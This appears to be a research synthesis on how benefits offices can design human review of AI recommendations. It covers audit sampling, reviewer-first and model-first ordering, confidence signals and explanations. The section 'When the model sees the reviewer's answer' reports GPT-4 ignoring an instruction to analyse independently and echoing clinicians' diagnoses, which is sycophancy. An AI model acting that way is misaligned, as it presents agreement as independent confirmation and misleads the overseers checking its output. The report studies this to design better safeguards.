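Suppose an office automates only claims where the model is at least 99% certain, and wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of those decisions are wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, a random sample of n cases would contain no errors with probability 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 299, so 299 cases without an error are enough. If the sample contains one error, the office needs 473 cases to support the same conclusion, and with two errors it needs 628. It should fix the sample size and the number of errors it will tolerate in advance, because extending the sample until the result looks good raises the chance of wrongly concluding that the error rate is below 1%.

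The required sample size hardly depends on how many decisions the system makes. An office that automates 50,000 claims a year would review 299 of them, or 0.6%. But the sample must contain no errors, and even if the true error rate were only 0.5%, 299 cases would contain at least one error 78% of the time, so most offices should plan for a larger sample. Auditors also miss errors, and if they catch only 80% of them, the minimum rises from 299 to 373. An office that wants the same assurance about self-employed claimants needs a separate sample of them.

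### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Auditors who check very accurate decisions may read hundreds of files without finding a mistake. People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. They also raised more false alarms there, 27% compared with 20%, though that difference could be chance. Prevalence was not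 the only thing that changed, because the radiologists knew the laboratory reading was an experiment, but one would expect them to be more careful with real patients.

When targets are rare, people seem to become much less ready to report one, but no worse on average at telling targets from other items. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found this in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The smaller studies found larger drops in readiness to report, so the pooled estimate may be too high. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention instead.

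A model's errors can be rare targets too. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), people looked for a T among similar shapes while a simulated model drew a box around the shape it had picked. The researchers varied the model's accuracy from 50% to 95%. When it was very accurate, participants were less likely to notice its errors, and they had more trouble with targets it had missed than with boxes around the wrong shape.

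Another argument for selective automation is that it makes errors more common among the claims people review. Suppose a model is right on 99% of 900 claims and on 60% of another 100 that it is uncertain about. If officers review all 1,000 claims, the model is wrong on 49 of them, or about 5%. If they review only the 100 uncertain claims, it is wrong on 40%.

The same arithmetic is also a reason to mix audit cases into the ordinary queue. If the office adds 20 randomly chosen automated claims to the 100 uncertain ones, about a third of the model's answers in the queue will still be wrong. The office would have to hide the recommendation on all 120 claims so that the audit cases don't stand out, but hiding it on uncertain cases did almost no harm in the fact-checking experiment. Officers might still recognise some audit cases because they look simple. None of these studies tested such a queue.

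*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) provides some field evidence that the mix of cases matters. In the study, 290 people on a medical labelling platform looked for cancerous blood cells, which made up 20% of the unlabelled images. They also saw images with known answers, mixed in with the unlabelled ones, and received feedback on those. Seeded errors in a review queue work in a similar way. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but mistook more healthy cells for cancerous ones.

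## Choosing when the reviewer sees the recommendation

The office has to decide when an officer reviewing a claim sees the recommendation. In *model-first review*, it is visible from the start. In *reviewer-first review*, it appears only after the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision. Reviewer-first review is meant to prevent anchoring, which is the tendency to stay too close to an answer one has already seen. In experiments, it makes people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but also less likely to follow right ones.

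### The two procedures

| | Model-first | Reviewer-first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the case opens | The file and the recommendation appear together | Only the file appears |
| What the reviewer records | A final decision | A provisional decision, preferably with a confidence rating, and later a final decision |
| What the system locks | Nothing before the final decision | The provisional decision, once the recommendation appears |
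| What the reviewer may revise | Anything until the final decision | The decision itself, which the system saves separately from the provisional one |

Locking the provisional decision prevents an officer from editing it to match the recommendation, which would leave no record that they had changed their mind.

Researchers often use a reviewer-first procedure called the judge-advisor system. In the version described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people make a prediction and rate their confidence, see the AI's advice, then make a final prediction and rate their confidence again. Radiologists call this order "second-reader" use, and many approved AI products for medical imaging follow it, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. A stricter form of model-first review has people look at the AI's output before the case, rather than showing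 both together. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the researchers told readers to examine the AI's annotations before the original scans.

### Veterinary radiologists in both orders

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. An AI tool estimated the likelihood of every finding and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven of the radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight saw it only after making their own diagnoses, which they could then revise.

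The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had identified it. They chose many images on which the panel disagreed to make the task harder.

| | Model-first | Reviewer-first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
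| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Requests for a colleague's opinion on findings that the radiologist saw and the AI did not flag | 11% | 6% |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only for findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree most.

Each finding is either present or absent, so we can calculate override rates from the accuracy figures. The catch rate was 66% for reviewer-first radiologists and 62% for the model-first group, and the mistaken-override rates were 6% and 4%. The reviewer-first group therefore agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. These differences are imprecise because the standard errors range from 1 to 4 percentage points. Across all findings, the model-first group was 91% accurate, the reviewer-first group was 90% accurate, and the AI alone was 94% accurate.

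The clearest evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% threshold. A finding rated 58% looks much like one rated 62%, but only the second gets a triangle. Model-first radiologists marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it. For reviewer-first radiologists, the figures were 25% and 40%. The order made little difference for flagged findings that needed immediate care, which the two groups marked as present 67% and 65% of the time. The researchers made this last comparison only after seeing their main results, but it suggests people anchor less when they know a finding is serious.

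Reviewer-first radiologists rarely changed their diagnoses after seeing the AI's. They revised only 70 of 10,560, equal to about 5% of the number that had initially differed from the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort and that people find it hard to reverse a decision. Reviewer-first review may therefore lead people to anchor on their own first answer instead of the model's.

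Having reviewers go first may also discourage them from asking for help. A radiologist who sees something the AI did not flag has a reason to consult a colleague, but reviewer-first radiologists did so about half as often as the others. For critical findings, the rates were 9% for reviewer-first radiologists and 22% for the others. These rates are uncertain too, because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

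Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's recommendation did not take measurably longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but those who decided first rated the AI much lower for speeding up their work.

The radiologists had one image per dog and no clinical history, so they had little independent information for correcting the AI. Reviewers with more information might benefit more from deciding before they see the recommendation. The form also set every finding to "absent" by default, so a provisional "absent" could mean that the radiologist had ruled the finding out or had never considered it. A provisional decision should start blank, which is an easy way for an office to avoid this ambiguity.

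Fogliato and colleagues note that Buçinca and colleagues, in an earlier experiment with laypeople, also found that people relied less on wrong advice when they decided before seeing it.

### Clinicians and a language model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the two orders with a system that could explain its answers. Seventy American physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, then a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The graders, also physicians, did not know which group each answer came from.

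The 27 clinicians in the model-first group could use a specially prompted version of GPT-4 from the beginning. The 43 in the reviewer-first group first answered using conventional resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. It gave its own analysis, compared it with theirs and criticised each diagnosis. The clinicians then had to decide whether to revise their answers.

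| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Reviewer-first | 82% |
| Model-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the reviewer-first group's provisional answers, so those clinicians gained about 7 points after consulting the AI. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points.

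The gap was wider on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would determine a patient's care. Model-first clinicians scored 8.9 points higher on these parts of the answer (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons in a trial that the researchers call exploratory, so the result needs replication.

On the same parts of the answer, reviewer-first clinicians raised their provisional score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12 (8% of cases). Model-first clinicians may have been misled just as often, but this can't be checked because they recorded no provisional answers.

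These clinicians were much readier to change their answers than the veterinary radiologists, so committing to an answer first doesn't always stop people from considering the recommendation. One likely reason for the difference is that the clinicians' system gave arguments for each disagreement and required a response, whereas the radiologists saw only percentages and triangles.

Model-first cases took an average of 631 seconds and reviewer-first cases 688, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six reviewer-first clinicians who did not follow the instructions, that group's average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant. An office should allow some extra time for reviewer-first review, despite the result with the veterinary radiologists.

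### When the model sees the reviewer's answer

In reviewer-first review, the model can also anchor on the reviewer's answers. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answers, but transcripts suggested that it was not doing so. The researchers then checked 29 cases from each group, comparing the AI's diagnoses with the three that reviewer-first clinicians had proposed. The AI's list contained all three diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the clinician's list and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

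The sample was small and covered only two of the six cases, but a difference between 48% and 3% is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers link the difference to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training on human ratings can encourage.

An AI that copies the reviewer's answer is a poor check on it. Suppose an officer and a model are each right about 80% of claims, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. When the officer is wrong, the model disagrees 80% of the time. Now suppose the model is given the officer's answer and copies it in half of all cases. When they agree, they are right only 86% of the time, and the model disagrees with only 40% of the officer's errors. The officer may still treat agreement as independent confirmation.

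The system listed five diagnoses, so whenever it repeated all three of the clinician's, it had room for only two new ones. Clinicians who gave their own diagnoses first may have scored lower partly because they received less independent advice, and a better-designed system might narrow the gap between the two orders.

The remedy is to generate the model's answer before the model sees the reviewer's. The office's software can send the model only the case file, save its answer and reveal it once the officer has committed to one. If the office also wants the two answers compared, it can request that separately and leave the saved answer unchanged. An instruction in the prompt is not a reliable substitute, because the system in the trial had one and the problem still occurred. Newer models may follow such an instruction better than GPT-4, but withholding the reviewer's answer works with any model.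 Officers' opinions can also reach a model through case notes, so the software should leave out notes that contain a proposed decision.

### Who changes their mind

Other reviewer-first experiments show how often people switch to the AI's answer and whether they are right to do so. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. Participants answered before seeing any AI output, again after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and again after seeing its diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

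After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students said they had changed their minds 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. Over the whole sequence, participants' accuracy rose from 49% to 63% when the AI was right and fell from 62% to 58% when it was wrong. The drop was larger among students (9.6 points) than among qualified radiographers (4.3 points). So people can follow wrong advice even after recording their own answer. Participants' overall accuracy still improved with a poor AI, partly because it was only 52% unaided. Many participants viewed the X-rays on a phone, so the experiment is weak evidence of accuracy in a hospital.

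In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms with the AI output and their own earlier answers in front of them. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. Of these changes, 61% moved closer to the judgement of two experts and 37% moved further away. The study had no second reading without AI, so some of the changes may have come from simply looking again.

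The residents changed 27% of the categories they had given a confidence of 2 out of 5, but only 3.6% of those they had given a 5. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the same pattern in 206 disagreements between 27 participants and an AI. The more confident participants had been, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58), regardless of whether either answer was correct.

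This is sensible if confident reviewers are usually right. An office can check by recording how confident reviewers are in each provisional decision and comparing that with outcomes. If reviewers are wrong as often when they are sure as when they are unsure, reviewer-first review will mainly prevent their mistakes from being corrected.

### Showing the evidence before the recommendation

A weaker version of reviewer-first review changes only the order in which people see the AI output and the source material. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 278 people who rated four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read a product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and then whichever they had not yet seen. They rated the product after each step. The researchers made some summaries positive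 and others negative, so the summaries sometimes contradicted the reviews.

On a five-point scale, the AI summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points toward its own view when it came before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had a similar influence in either position. People were also poor judges of what had influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 28%. An office therefore can't measure a recommendation's influence on its officers just by asking them.

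The experiment's task had no right answers, so the results cannot show which order leads to better decisions. They do suggest that the recommendation will have less influence if the screen opens with the bank statements and the landlord's letter than if it opens with "refuse". However, participants had to go through the material in order, while an officer in a hurry can scroll straight to the recommendation.

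People can also commit to a method before they see its result. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, built such commitments into a system in which AI agents carry out social science research. A human researcher must approve the research question, and then the strategy for identifying cause and effect, before seeing the final estimates. The researcher also decides whether to publish. As in preregistration, where scientists publish their plan before they analyse the data, the aim is to prevent an attractive result from influencing the choice of method.

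Expert graders found critical failures in 16% of the system's research runs, compared with 72% when AI agents worked without these approvals and also wrote their own code for data processing and estimation. A smaller test separated the effect of the approvals from that of the code. With fixed data-processing code, 20% of runs failed with human approvals and 35% failed without them. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers also did not test what happens if people see the results before they approve the method, so the experiment is stronger evidence for human checks than for any particular order.

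A benefits office could borrow the idea by asking officers, before they see the recommendation, what would settle the case. An officer might write, "Approve if the landlord confirms the rent." This commits the officer to a test instead of an answer, which might make it easier to accept a good recommendation later. None of these studies tested this with case reviewers.

### Which order to use

Compared with model-first review, reviewer-first review should catch more of the model's errors and produce more mistaken overrides. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, ΔC the increase in the catch rate and ΔM the increase in the mistaken-override rate. Reviewer-first review does less harm when

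e × ΔC × (cost of a missed error) > (1 − e) × ΔM × (cost of a mistaken override).

In the veterinary experiment, ΔC was about 4 percentage points and ΔM about 2. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, reviewer-first review is better only when more than a third of recommendations are wrong. The AI in that experiment was wrong about 6% of the time, so a missed error would have to be about eight times as harmful as a mistaken override for reviewer-first review to be better. These estimates are too rough for another office to copy, but they show why model-first review tends to be better when the model is highly accurate.

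Independent information can reverse this. If officers phone the landlord before they decide, more of their disagreements with the model will be correct, which raises ΔC and lowers ΔM. Model-first review also gives them less reason to phone, since the screen already shows an answer.

| Situation | Better order |
| --- | --- |
| The model is very accurate and reviewers see only the same file | Model-first, if a person has to review the case at all |
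| Reviewers can obtain independent information, and a missed error is much worse than a mistaken override | Reviewer-first |
| A delay or a mistaken override is the greater danger | Model-first |
| The office has just introduced the model or extended it to a new group | Reviewer-first, until the office knows how accurate the model and its reviewers are |

No experiment has tested all these combinations, so an office with enough cases should randomly assign some cases to each order and compare the results. An office that needs two fully independent opinions can hide the recommendation from the reviewer altogether, as in blinded double reading.

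Having reviewers decide before they see the recommendation also produces the data needed to measure reliance, because a final decision alone may just repeat the recommendation. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) gives this as the reason for asking workers to choose first. When answers are numerical, researchers can calculate how far people move toward the recommendation. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts' estimates with AI were on average about halfway between their unaided estimates and the AI's.

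An office that prefers model-first review can collect this data by using reviewer-first review on a random tenth of its cases. The sample would show what officers know without the model, but it would probably understate how much they follow the model in other cases, because people seem to follow it less once they have committed to an answer.

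## Choosing what the reviewer is shown

Whichever order an office chooses, it must also decide how much of the model's output the officer sees. The table lists the main options, starting with the least directive.

| Display | In the housing case | What it should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence only | The income records, sorted into those for and against refusal | Help the officer reach an independent judgement |
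| Flagged passages | A highlighted deposit on a bank statement | Show the officer where to look |
| Bare recommendation | "Refuse" | Pass on the model's answer quickly |
| Recommendation with confidence | "Refuse", with "70%" or an amber light | Show how much checking the case needs |
| Recommendation with explanation | "Refuse", with a paragraph of reasons | Let the officer check the reasoning |

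A good display would raise the catch rate without raising the mistaken-override rate. In experiments, many displays have either raised both rates or lowered both.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In an evidence-only design, which researchers also call *hypothesis-driven*, the system helps the reviewer examine a case but proposes no answer. The reviewer has no recommendation to override, so an office has to judge the design by the final decisions.

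Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared this design with recommendations in an online experiment with 290 people. Participants saw 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a given theme was present. One group had no AI, and another could explore evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. Three more groups saw a recommendation, one on its own, one with an explanation and uncertainty cues, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. GPT-4 produced the AI material, which was right 70% of the time.

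The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how well they told real themes from false ones. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Compared with having no AI, a recommendation alone lowered this threshold by 0.19 standard deviations, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Showing only the evidence lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but knowing more did not prevent the shift.

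An investigator whose threshold fell in this way would accuse more innocent people and miss fewer guilty ones, and a count of total errors might not show the change. A lower threshold isn't always harmful, because participants without AI were very reluctant to say "yes", and in some jobs that reluctance is a problem. The case that the evidence-only design avoids the shift is weaker than it first appears, because with standard errors of 0.06, the difference between 0.09 and 0.19 could be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides better evidence about the effect of explanations than about the effect of bare recommendations.

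Evidence-only review took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for a bare recommendation. It also withholds the model's answer, which reduces accuracy when the model is better than the reviewer. It therefore makes sense to try it on cases where the model is unsure. In the fact-checking experiment, hiding GPT-4o's probabilities on such cases hardly reduced accuracy.

### Flagged passages

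Flags show the reviewer where to look without recommending a decision. A correct flag should help the reviewer notice a problem, but an incorrect one can suggest a problem that isn't there, and a missing one can lead to an omission error.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI models check 15-second AI-generated product ads and flag faults such as a garbled label or a mispronounced brand name. Reviewers must accept or reject every finding and can add problems the models missed. Five company reviewers checked 120 ads this way. Two people, one of them from the original five, later reviewed 60 of the ads without seeing the findings.

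On those 60 ads, reviewers who saw the findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, compared with 26% for those who did not. The person who reviewed the ads both ways marked 57% with the findings and 19% without. Extra time did not explain the gap, because reviewers without the findings marked far fewer scenes even in their slower reviews.

The findings may have helped reviewers spot real defects, or they may have led them to see defects that weren't there. Reviewers accepted 75% of the product findings. But when the researchers tested the product-checking model on other scenes, which people had labelled without seeing its output, only 46% of the scenes it flagged were defective.

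Accepting 75% of the findings may not have been over-reliance, because the reviewed ads differed from the labelled set. The model flagged 70% of scenes in the reviewed ads and 47% in the labelled set, so the reviewed ads probably had more defects, and flags are right more often when defects are common. The figures for the labelled set imply that the model flagged about 90% of defective scenes and a third of sound ones. If it did the same on the reviewed ads, roughly 65% of their scenes were defective and 83% of its flags were right. In that case, the acceptance rate was reasonable, and the people working without the findings missed more than half of the defects. But the model may have raised more false alarms on the reviewed ads, and Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust.

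Reviewers rejected 153 of 187 pronunciation flags, so they did not accept everything. They were less reliable at marking product problems that the product-checking model had not flagged. In scenes that several people reviewed, 26 of 29 such problems were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 that the model had flagged.

An office that uses flags should therefore still ask about the unflagged parts of a file. The company's form has questions about every aspect of an ad, whether or not the AI found a fault. If the form had left out the script question whenever the AI found nothing wrong, the question would have been missing from 60 of the 88 reviews in which people reported a script problem.

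### A bare recommendation

A recommendation shown on its own is quick to read, but the reviewer can only tell whether it is good by examining the case.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured how often people overrode an AI when it was wrong and when it was right. They asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts had decided the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them. People who saw only the AI's verdict overrode 44% of its wrong recommendations and 32% of its right ones. They were right 62% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

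A recommendation can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions and could always decline to answer. They designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to the AI reduced "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% and right answers from 27% to 9%. The effect occurred whether people asked for the advice or received it without asking. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect but did not remove it.

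The advice in these experiments was always wrong, so they cannot show how much correct advice would have helped. The drop in "I don't know" answers still matters for a review step, because a benefits officer who feels sure will not phone the landlord to check. An office could put a "need more information" button beside "accept" and "override", but the button alone may not be enough, since the participants almost stopped using a similar option.

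### A recommendation with a confidence signal

A confidence signal should encourage reviewers to accept correct recommendations and check doubtful ones, so it must vary from case to case. A general statement such as "this system is 90% accurate" can make reviewers more or less willing to follow the model, but it can't show them which recommendations are wrong.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested both kinds of signal together. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put a clinically significant error into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating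 and a traffic light for each case, both based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This difference covers cases with both right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether the physicians caught more errors, accepted more right advice or both. The trial also can't separate the effects of the light and the benchmark figure, but physicians could have learned which cases to doubt only from the light.

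The light gives the reviewer partly independent information. The other models receive no more information about the patient than ChatGPT does, so they add no new evidence about the case. But they were trained differently and may interpret the same evidence differently, much as a colleague can spot a mistake by rereading a file. A confidence figure from the recommending model itself is less independent, because a misunderstanding that produces a wrong answer can also make the model confident in it.

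The benefit shrinks if the models share errors. Suppose a model makes wrong recommendations on 100 of 1,000 claims. A light based on other models turns red for 80% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones, and is otherwise green, so 20 wrong recommendations get a green light. If the other models share half of the first model's errors, at least 50 wrong recommendations get a green light.

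| | Separate errors | Half of errors shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations with a red light | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations with a green light | 20 | 60 |
| Right recommendations with a green light | 810 | 810 |
| Chance that a green-lit recommendation is wrong | 2.4% | 6.9% |

Officers who check less carefully when they see green would now let through up to three times as many errors, even though the display would look the same. Models are especially likely to share an error when they all receive the same faulty input. If the software has recorded an insurance payment as monthly income, three more models given the extracted figure will probably also report that the claimant earns too much. They would be more likely to detect the mistake if they were given the original bank statement.

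The trial was a favourable test because the researchers had planted the errors, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Similar models may find it harder to detect mistakes that a language model makes by itself. Before an office introduces a light, it should run the checking models on past cases where the recommendation was wrong, and count how often the light would have been green.

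The display should also avoid making small differences in probability look large. The veterinary radiologists in the previous section responded very differently to findings just above and just below the threshold for a red triangle. A change from green to amber could have a similar effect. Showing the probability beside the colour would at least let the officer see when a case is close to the boundary.

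### A recommendation with a written explanation

An explanation should help reviewers accept correct recommendations for good reasons and notice when the reasons for a wrong one are flawed. Experiments have found more evidence that explanations help with the first than with the second.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) was an influential early test of image explanations. In it, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from models designed to be systematically biased, and some included heatmaps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with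 them, but the difference between those two drops could be due to chance. The heatmaps therefore did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. A written explanation might be easier to check, though, because a heatmap shows only which parts of the image influenced the model.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on written explanations. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 real submissions to a health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. Seventy-two evaluators were staff, judges or others connected with MIT Solve, and the rest were students. They made 3,002 decisions, some without AI, some with GPT-4's recommendations alone, and some with its recommendations and written reasons. A timer gave them two and a half minutes for each submission.

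An earlier draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, shows how often evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's. Some of GPT-4's rejections depended on criteria that evaluators could check, such as whether a prototype existed. Others depended on judgement, such as whether a submission was good enough to justify an external reviewer's time.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Agreement without AI | With recommendation | With recommendation and explanation |
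| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advance | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject, on a criterion evaluators could check | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Reject, as a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Explanations increased agreement among both experts and students, but only where they had little to check the explanations against. Some of the extra agreement could have been useful, because evaluators without AI advanced 68% of submissions when the organisers wanted to reject more than half. But in the 2025 paper, people given explanations made no better decisions than those given only recommendations, though both groups did better than people working alone.

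Explanations also reduced correct overrides. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the study, which concludes that evaluators relied on persuasive text instead of checking independently. Evaluators who saw explanations more often followed GPT-4 in rejecting submissions that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In this version, recommendations improved decisions only when they were shown without explanations. The experts' opinions are an imperfect measure of an innovation's promise, but the result is a serious warning for offices that review cases quickly.

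The format of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a standard answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each (a *differential diagnosis*), or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (a *chain of thought*).

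| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | Catch rate | Mistaken-override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | +2.5 points | 20–37% | 12–25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 70% | 6–9% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was correct. The figures for GPT-4 and for overrides with the differential diagnosis count only the first diagnosis listed. Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

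Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. In the table, radiologists caught a larger share of errors with step-by-step reasoning than with a differential diagnosis, but about the same share as with a standard answer. Compared with the standard answer, step-by-step reasoning mainly led radiologists to accept more correct diagnoses. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, but the format kept an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this.

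The catch rates are based on few cases, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 in each format, and not always on the same ones. The low rate for differential diagnoses is still striking. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop considering other diagnoses.

Other experiments also give little reason to expect explanations alone to improve decisions. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), narrative explanations made people rely somewhat more on AI predictions but did not substantially change how accurate people's decisions were, however persuasive the text was.

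*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye-tracking and found that when the software explained its advice, users looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be checking. They valued the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted. Three participants did not notice the explanations.

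If explanations draw attention away from the evidence, an office should keep them short and link each reason to its source. An officer shown only "Income is £300 over the limit" has to trust the software, but one shown "Income includes a £1,900 deposit on 3 March", with a link to the bank statement, can check the deposit and in this case would find the insurance payment. None of these experiments compared linked and unlinked explanations, but the results from MIT Solve suggest that text is most persuasive when readers have no facts to test it against.

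Explanations can also reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and saw an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override the profit-maximising recommendation, which a lender may have legal or moral reasons to do. Participants whose bonuses depended on repayment tended to avoid the explanations. An office that wants reviewers to look for discrimination therefore should not make explanations optional or reward reviewers only for predictive accuracy.

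### Breaking a recommendation into parts

A system that uses several kinds of evidence can show a separate verdict for each. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues gave some participants one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, as well as the overall recommendation. They also varied whether the verdicts came with written explanations.

| Display | Catch rate | Mistaken-override rate | Right decisions |
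| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall verdict | 44% | 32% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 36% | 28% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 40% | 28% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 35% | 23% | 66.9% |

Both rates were lower with every fuller display. People followed the AI more often but did not get better at telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones. Their decisions improved only because the AI was right three times out of four.

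Across all four groups, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases. They replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 20.8% of all cases and corrected an error in 9.7%, so overrides introduced errors more than twice as often as they fixed them. Random overrides would have introduced three errors for every one they fixed, so participants had some ability to recognise bad advice.

The separate verdicts affected people's decisions only when they agreed. People then followed the overall recommendation more often, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. In a real system, agreement may be a sign that the answer is right, so it can be reasonable to give it some weight. But people seem to find agreement convincing without knowing whether it is informative, which is a danger for a traffic light based on models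 that share errors.

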